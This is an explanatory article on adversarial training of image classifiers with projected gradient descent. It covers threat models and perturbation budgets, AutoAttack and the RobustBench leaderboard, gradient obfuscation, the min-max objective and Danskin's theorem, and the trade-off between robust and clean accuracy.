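# Adversarial training with projected gradient attacks and the reuse of robust pretrained models

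## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models, especially image classifiers, harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input within a fixed limit to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered version. The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes a series of small changes, each in the direction that raises the error fastest. Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training and a great deal of data, so practitioners often start from the published weights of an adversarially trained model and adapt them to their own task.

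Adversarial training addresses adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly and an altered copy that it labels differently, although a person would take the two for the same picture. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such alterations by searching for the change that maximised a network's prediction error. The same alterations could mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data, so they were not an accident of one training run.

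Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they are nearly linear. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Shifting one input slightly in the direction that lowers the score has little effect, but doing so for thousands of inputs at once can lower the score a lot.

### What the attacker may do

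A claim that a model is robust can be checked only if it specifies what the attacker can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this specification the threat model and want it to cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In image classification, the goal is usually to cause any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. The standard assumption about knowledge is a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights and every detail of the defence. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box attacker, who can only query the model or knows even less, but the reverse does not hold.

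The threat model limits the attacker to a perturbation budget ε, the size of the largest change allowed. The attacker looks for a change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, such that the model's prediction for x + δ differs from the true label of the image x. The norm defines the size of δ, so the choice of norm determines which changes fit within the budget.

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colours per pixel, has 3,072 such values. The ℓ∞ norm measures an alteration by its largest change to any one value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows all 3,072 values to change at once, each by at most 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale 8/255 is about 0.031.

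The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the alteration, the square root of the sum of squared changes. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the rescaled picture, the attacker can move every value by about 2 levels, or only one value by about 128. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, for example, the attacker can switch twelve colour values from fully off to fully on, or move all 3,072 by about one level each. An ℓ∞ attacker therefore tends to spread a faint pattern over the whole image, while an ℓ1 attacker can make a few strong specks, so a model that withstands one may well fail against the other.

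Researchers set these budgets by convention, keeping them small enough that the right answer should stay the same. This excludes many changes that would not fool a person either, such as a slight rotation. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real attacks well, but they argue that a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. That seems right, but a good score under an ℓ∞ budget is still no evidence of safety against an attacker who ignores the budget.

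### Datasets, networks and checkpoints

Most of the research uses three collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and deer. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly process them at around 224 by 224 pixels. Adversarial training takes much more computation on ImageNet because the images are larger and more numerous.

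Most of the networks are convolutional networks or vision transformers. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Wide residual networks are convolutional networks with many filters per layer, in which each block adds its result to its own input. WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. ConvNeXt is a convolutional family from 2022 that uses some design choices from transformers. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and compute the features of each patch using information from all the others.

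A checkpoint is a saved set of a network's weights. It is called robust if it came from adversarial training and standard otherwise. Most of the network is the backbone, which turns an image into a list of numerical features. The last layer is the head, which turns those features into one score per class. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a checkpoint on a new task, normally with a new head because the classes are different.

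### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a named attack alters the images within a named budget. The two can differ greatly. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, an ordinary wide residual network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A 2018 network that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

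Robust accuracy concerns the worst case, so testing with random noise of the same size would make a model look much more robust. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately.

Calculating a model's true robust accuracy would require checking every permitted alteration of every test image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method does it efficiently. In practice, evaluators run an attack and count the images on which it fails. Because the attack may have missed adversarial versions of some of those images, the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust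 accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. A weak attack, or a strong one with a badly chosen step size, makes a model look more robust than it is.

### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can unintentionally make PGD fail without making the model robust. PGD relies on the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) changes with each colour value. If a defender adds a step before the network that rounds every colour to one of a few levels, the gradient through that step is zero, because rounding is flat almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow and cannot find the adversarial images, even though they still exist.

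In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, each under the threat model its designers had stated.

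Their remedy for the rounding case is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model forwards as usual, but replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. Since rounding barely changes the image, the approximation can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many steps. For defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Some defences ran a long optimisation loop on each input, which made gradients vanish or explode. For these, they rewrote the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

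Athalye and colleagues found no sign that adversarial training with PGD hides gradients, and the Mądry network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.031. That result did a lot to make the method the default, and it still is.

Athalye and colleagues also published a list of warning signs for hidden gradients, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, a black-box attack beating a white-box attack, or an attack with no limit on its changes still failing on some images. Other researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test, though Athalye and colleagues had not claimed it was. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued from work on randomised defences that the signs miss some cases of hidden gradients, and that passing the checklist therefore proves little.

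### AutoAttack

By 2020 there were many defences against adversarial examples but no common test for them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a test that needs no tuning, partly because plain PGD can fail for numerical reasons. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the model assigns to the true class. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant pushes the probabilities to that extreme without changing its predictions. For one CIFAR-10 network, the gradient was zero for almost every colour value, and the network classified 79.67% of test images correctly under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under the full set of attacks.

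The set, AutoAttack, has four members:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. This loss takes the gap between the scores of the true class and the target class and divides it by another gap between scores, so that a constant multiplying all the scores cancels out.
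- FAB, also aimed at nine target classes, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer instead of the most damaging one within the budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because each can miss adversarial examples that another finds. Croce and Hein found a model on which APGD with cross-entropy overstated robustness by 89 percentage points compared with the best single attack. The largest overstatements for FAB and Square Attack were 59 and 70 points, while APGD with the new loss was always off by less than 12.

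AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models that use no randomness. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than that of the model's designers, who had used an attack with 180 restarts that required far more computation.

### RobustBench and its rules

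RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, ranks models by these scores. Its CIFAR-10 table includes one ordinary model, in the last row, so *VanillaBench*'s objection that it offers none for comparison is a little too strong. Still, a single row shows little about what each kind of network loses by being made robust.

The budgets are fixed at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for the CIFAR datasets, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The founding paper mentions ℓ1 only as a possible extension. Croce and colleagues also restrict entries to keep out models that defeat standard attacks without being robust. A model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, must be deterministic, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. An entry also needs a public paper and a checkpoint that the organisers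 can test, though they may temporarily list a model without a checkpoint and mark it as unverified.

Even so, the leaderboard's organisers do not treat AutoAttack's result as final. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, the software issues a warning, since a black-box attack should not do better than a white-box one. A network whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy prompted this rule. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it further to 7.40%. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained for each model.

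MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations of the features around their average. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the top MeanSparse entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the same network without the operation. Under APGD combined with BPDA, an attack adapted to MeanSparse, its score falls to 73.10%. The apparent gain disappears, though the small deficit means little because the two versions faced different attacks. The same happens with a second CIFAR-10 network, whose score falls from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for the original. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the MeanSparse score falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.67% for the original.

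In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own. An AutoAttack score deserves more trust on a plain adversarially trained network than on one with added defence components. On the Mądry network, Croce and colleagues found only 0.03 points between the best attack on record and the runner-up, after years of attempts.

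Certified robustness relies on a proof that no alteration within the budget can change the model's answer. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. The two bounds are close for one small five-layer network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at 32.24% proven and 32.64% measured by attack, but that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

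## The min-max objective and the projected gradient attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training data. In adversarial training, an attacker alters every input before the model learns from it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

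In this formula, θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of allowed changes δ, such as all changes with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. E is the average over the data.

In the inner maximization, the weights are fixed and the attacker looks for the allowed change to an input that raises the loss on that input the most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the average loss low after these changes. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate change for every input.

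The objective is attractive because if the loss on an input is small under the worst allowed change, it is small under every allowed change, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. In practice, trainers have to approximate the maximum, so this guarantee is only as good as the approximation.

Mądry and colleagues trace the formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed in the 1930s and 1940s to choose the decision rule with the smallest maximum risk. Robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that plans for the worst case of uncertain data, had studied such problems for decades. In machine learning, Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on adversarial examples in 2014. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes the altered input in one step:

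x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. FGSM would solve the inner problem exactly if the loss were linear over the allowed region.

Two teams, led by Ruitong Huang and Uri Shaham, published versions of the min-max problem in 2015, but both used one-step attacks. Shaham's team reported 70% accuracy against one such attack, FGSM, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. The reported accuracy was therefore high because FGSM is a weak attack.

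### Projected gradient descent and the training loop

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image. Projected gradient descent takes K shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.

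The update uses the sign of the gradient because the attack is limited in the ℓ∞ norm. If no value may move by more than α in a step, the attacker does best, for a given gradient, by moving every value by the full α in whichever direction raises the loss, regardless of the size of its gradient entry. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead divides the gradient by its Euclidean length and steps in that direction, and the projection shortens the total change if its length exceeds ε.

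Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out adversarial training as an algorithm. With K steps and an ℓ∞ budget, it runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images x with their labels y.
2. Random start: for each colour value, draw a starting change δ at random between −ε and ε.
3. Gradient: run the network on x + δ and compute how the loss changes with each colour value.
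4. Sign: keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient.
5. Step: add α times these signs to δ.
6. Projection: cut every entry of δ that lies outside the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest end of the range.
7. Clipping: cut every value of x + δ that lies below 0 or above 1 back to 0 or 1, so that the result is a valid image.
8. Go back to the gradient computation until the attack has taken K steps.
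9. Weight update: compute the loss on the final x + δ and its gradient with respect to the weights, average over the batch, and move the weights a small distance against that gradient.

The weights stay fixed while the attack runs, and the altered images stay fixed during the weight update. Clipping pixel values to the valid range cannot make the perturbation exceed its budget, because the original values were valid and clipping only moves a value back towards its original. Each pass through the data needs new adversarial examples, since the old ones were computed against weights that have since changed. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

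A colour value that starts at one end of its allowed range may have to travel 2ε to reach the other end, so K steps of size α cover every case only if Kα is at least 2ε. Goodwin and colleagues used α = 2.5ε/K, for a total of 2.5ε, which is the default in a widely used software package from Mądry's group. With ε = 8/255 and seven steps, this rule gives a step of about 2.9/255. Mądry and colleagues had used 2/255, for a total of 14/255, slightly short of the full width of 16/255.

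Larger steps cover the distance sooner but can jump back and forth over a narrow peak of the loss. Using more steps allows each to be smaller, but every step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks, so Goodwin and colleagues' claim that PGD converges to the optimal change as K grows is too strong. Croce and Hein note that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, which have only one peak or valley.

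### A worked example

Suppose a model takes two inputs, a and b, and computes the score 2a − b. It predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.2), whose true class is positive, the score is 0.80, so the model is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), the two-class form of cross-entropy, which rises as the score falls.

The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and takes steps of 0.04. To keep the numbers simple, it starts from the input itself. Lowering a and raising b both increase the loss, so the gradient signs are −1 and +1, respectively, at every step.

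| Step | Input after the step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.80 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.24) | 0.68 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.28) | 0.56 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.32), projected to (0.40, 0.30) | 0.50 |

The third step would move both values 0.12 away from where they began. The projection brings them back to a distance of 0.1, and further steps change nothing.

For a linear score, the exact worst case is easy to calculate. Changing one coordinate of the input can lower the score by at most ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the lowest possible score is the original score minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Here that is 0.80 − 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.50, the value that PGD reached. The score is still positive, and no attack can fool the model on this input unless the budget exceeds about 0.27.

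A step size that is too small can make the model look safer than it is, even with a linear score. Three steps of 0.01 lower the score only to 0.71. One FGSM step of 0.1 reaches (0.40, 0.30) directly, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. PGD's extra steps help only when the gradient changes along the way, as it does in a neural network.

The weight update then uses the altered input. With a learning rate of 1, it changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.15, −0.89). The worst-case score under the new weights is about 0.59, up from 0.50, so the model is now more robust on this example.

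### The first experiments

No formula gives the worst case for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues studied the inner problem by experiment. For a handful of test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed region and ran it until the loss stopped rising. On each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Adversarially trained networks had much lower final losses than ordinary ones.

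The runs ended at different altered images, about as far apart as random points in the region, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. The loss therefore has many separate peaks of similar height, and a single run of PGD will usually find one about as high as the others it could have found. This is good evidence about the peaks PGD can reach, but as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out an isolated, much higher peak that PGD never finds.

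They then trained networks on two datasets. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with a step size of 2/255 and ε = 8/255, and compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
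| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training raised the wide network's robust accuracy from almost zero to 45.8% under an attack with more steps than the seven used in training. Under the seven-step attack, its accuracy was 50.0%. Accuracy was higher on PGD examples made for other networks, at 64.2% for examples from an independently trained copy and 86.0% for those from an ordinary copy.

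Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust classification needs much larger networks than ordinary classification, because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole box around each image instead of a single point. Their clearest evidence comes from very small networks, which predicted the same class for every image when trained on PGD examples, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. On CIFAR-10, however, the extra width mostly recovered accuracy on unaltered images, adding 7.9 points there but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy.

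The other dataset was MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attack had a much larger budget, ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and took 40 steps of 0.01. The network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. The accuracy of a similar network with ordinary training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

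MNIST is an easy case because its digits are almost entirely black and white. The trained network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter acts as a threshold and outputs zero for every pixel below a certain brightness. This removes most of what an attacker can add to the dark background and leaves the digit intact. Colour photographs have no such gap between dark and bright. Even on MNIST, thresholding was not enough by itself, because when Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

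### PGD as a stand-in for all gradient attacks

Based on the restart experiments, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the loss and its gradient, would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. A network robust to PGD would then be robust to all first-order attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a system has to withstand every attacker with realistic computing power, but not one with unlimited power. Nearly all large-scale machine learning relies on first-order methods, so robustness to first-order attacks would cover most of what an attacker could try in practice.

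AutoAttack, a later ensemble of four attacks, allows a test of the conjecture. RobustBench lists 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the model from Mądry and colleagues, and the 2017 paper reports 45.8% under PGD-20, but these figures probably come from different weights. The RobustBench network correctly classifies 87.14% of the 10,000 clean test images and the paper's network 87.3%, a difference of more than ten images, while identical weights should give identical answers. Croce and Hein, who used original models where they could get them and otherwise retrained with the original code, also list a previously reported robust accuracy of 47.04% for this entry instead of 45.8%. AutoAttack therefore lowered the estimate for this network by 3.00 points, not the 1.8 points suggested by a comparison with the paper.

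Part of that drop came from better first-order attacks. APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, lowered accuracy to 44.75% with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and to 44.28% with AutoAttack's other loss, the difference of logits ratio. The conjecture was therefore only slightly optimistic on this network. Croce and Hein also ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, on networks from Mądry and colleagues and others trained with TRADES, a related training loss. At every step size, the attack levelled off at a lower loss than APGD reached. The 100,000 restarts could not have revealed this because they all used the same kind of search.

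The choice of loss matters more than the choice of step size. Croce and Hein averaged robust accuracy over 43 models designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Loss that the attack maximises | PGD with momentum, best common step size | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

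The Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. Replacing the fixed step size lowered the average by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy lowered it by four to five and a half points.

*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* explains why maximising cross-entropy makes for weak attacks. An attacker wants a wrong answer, but cross-entropy measures only how little probability the true class gets. Suppose one altered image gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The model is still right, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. Another gives the true class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, so the model is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first image and fail. The paper proposes maximising each wrong class's lead over the true class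 separately, then keeping the image with the largest lead. If each maximum is exact, this finds an image the model misclassifies whenever an allowed alteration can produce one.

The gap is very large on some defences. One CIFAR-10 network, trained by a method called adversarial interpolation, kept 71.40% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but only 37.54% when APGD used the targeted difference of logits ratio instead. Both attacks are first-order, but the conjecture still holds in a narrow sense because Mądry and colleagues were describing higher peaks of the loss, and the second attack maximises a different loss. However, a defender needs to know whether any attack will cause an error, and PGD on cross-entropy can miss many errors on networks that were not trained with plain adversarial training.

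On MNIST, the gradient-free Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own network to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD lowered it only to 90.57%. Mądry and colleagues had expected attackers without gradients to be weaker than those with them. The thresholds in the network's first layer are a likely reason for the result, since the gradient is zero wherever a pixel is below the threshold. The difference is only two points, but it is a reason not to rely on gradient attacks alone, even for a network trained with PGD.

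### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, even though the best attack will change once the weights do. Mądry and colleagues used a theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s to justify the claim that this update still lowers the worst-case loss.

For one image, φ(θ) denotes the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the allowed changes δ. If the set of allowed changes is closed and bounded, and the gradient of L with respect to θ is continuous in both θ and δ, Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction h. This rate is the largest value of h · ∇_θL(θ, x + δ*, y) over all the maximisers δ*. If there is only one maximiser, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of L with δ* held fixed. In the linear example, the worst input stays at (0.40, 0.30) for any small change of the weights, so the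 update used the exact gradient of the worst-case loss.

Many neural networks break these conditions because they contain ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, or max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values. Both can create kinks where the loss has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy so little of the space that training will not land on one. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) also accepts that the exact conditions fail, and proves convergence under different ones, including a limit on how fast the gradient changes. ReLU networks do not strictly satisfy that condition either, though the paper cites results that the loss of very large networks is nearly smooth.

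PGD also finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues respond that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller set of changes, so the update lowers the worst-case loss over that set. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee a lower worst-case loss over the full budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that covers networks that aren't differentiable everywhere but still requires an optimal attack. It includes a case where the gradient is zero at a point that is not the maximum, so training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) calls adversarial training a heuristic for this reason, though it works well in practice against the norm used in training.

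A more serious objection applies even when the attack is perfect. Mądry and colleagues had inferred from the theorem, as a corollary, that at any maximiser a step against the gradient lowers the worst-case loss if the gradient is nonzero. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that the corollary is false because the step can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

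The mistake is in the last line of the proof. Mądry and colleagues showed that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and concluded that the opposite step lowers it. This follows for a smooth function, but where two attacks tie for the maximum, the worst-case loss has a kink and can rise in both directions. Cevher, Latorre's coauthor, gives the simplest case, the maximum of xδ over all δ between −1 and 1. This maximum equals |x|, and at x = 0 every δ attains it. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the descent step moves x to the left and increases |x|. The example is limited because x = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could have improved it.

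An update based on one attack can raise the worst-case loss even when a different update would lower it. Suppose a model has two weights, both currently zero, and two attacks tie on an image. Apart from a constant, the loss is θ₁ + 2θ₂ under the first attack and θ₁ − 2θ₂ under the second. An update with learning rate η that uses only the first attack moves the weights to (−η, −2η). The loss falls by 5η under the first attack but rises by 3η under the second, so the worst-case loss rises by 3η. Reducing θ₁ alone would have lowered both losses.

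Latorre and colleagues propose a method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), to find such a direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the procedure and adapts it to language tasks. The trainer makes several adversarial examples, computes the gradient of the loss for each, and searches for the best weighted average of the gradients. In the two-weight example, the gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), and a step against it lowers the worst-case loss.

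Ties are a realistic possibility. Mądry and colleagues themselves found many distinct local maxima with nearly equal loss. Cevher reports the same pattern, in which attacks from different starting points produce altered images that are far apart but have similar losses. Exact ties may be rare, but a near tie has much the same effect once the weights move by more than a tiny amount.

Even so, one bad step need not ruin training. After the first update in the two-weight example, the second attack is stronger, so the next run of PGD should find it. An update against that attack moves the weights to (−2η, 0), where the worst-case loss is 2η lower than at the start. Two DDi updates with the same learning rate would have reached the same point. This argument can be made rigorous for losses that are convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) sets out the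 convex form of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient, a substitute for the gradient at a kink. Methods that follow subgradients with shrinking steps converge on convex problems, even though single steps may increase the loss. Deep networks are not convex in their weights, so the argument only makes success plausible for them.

Convergence can fail in simple settings too. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) models training as a game in which the attacker and classifier take turns making the best possible reply to each other's last move. It proves that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. A best reply is a far larger change than the small weight update of ordinary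 training, so the result shows a risk of the alternating scheme more than it describes what happens in a deep network.

The critique has changed little about how people train. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, training was more stable and robustness rose faster with DDi than with PGD, but the faster rise came early in training and in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features using statistics of the batch. DDi also needs several adversarial examples where PGD needs one. Latorre and colleagues found that PGD training still performs better for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, the usual kind in this research, and they write that current theory cannot explain why.

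## The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a 2019 network trained with TRADES, a loss function that balances clean and robust accuracy, has 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 84.92%, ten points below that of the ordinary network on the same list. This is a large drop, because most systems receive far more ordinary inputs than attacks. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, consider the drop in clean accuracy a reason companies rarely deploy robust models.

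Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that it improved clean accuracy on small training sets, especially of MNIST digits, much as ordinary data augmentation does, but reduced it as they added training images. The effect also depends on the kind of alteration. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Its accuracy on rotated and shifted images rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and its clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Researchers disagree about whether robustness to small pixel changes has to reduce clean accuracy.

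### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which the trade-off is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d remaining features is random, with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.8% of the time. On clean data, a classifier therefore does best to rely on this average and largely ignore x₁, which is wrong 5% of the time.

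An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. Their average is then centred on −0.03y, so a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong. The same budget can lower x₁ only from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this problem has no good compromise. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

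δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The factor comes from inputs on which the two kinds of feature disagree, such as those where x₁ points to the class +1 and the weak features look like those of the class −1. In clean data, these inputs belong to the class −1 and make up the 5% of that class for which x₁ is wrong. Under attack, they also come from the class +1, from the 95% of its examples for which x₁ is right and the attacker has shifted the weak features. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so a label that is correct in one is wrong in the other. Because 95% is 19 times 5%, each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

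The theorem requires an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of at least 2η and a reliable feature that is sometimes wrong (p < 1). The bound also gives no constraint once the clean error exceeds about 5.3%, because it then allows 100% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is exact, since a classifier that uses x₁ alone gets 95% on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, for a linear classifier and under slightly stricter conditions on η and p, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

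More data would not help, because the bound covers every possible classifier. The theorem therefore shows that some problems have an inherent trade-off, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. This fits the theory, but a linear model of digits is very different from a deep network trained on photographs.

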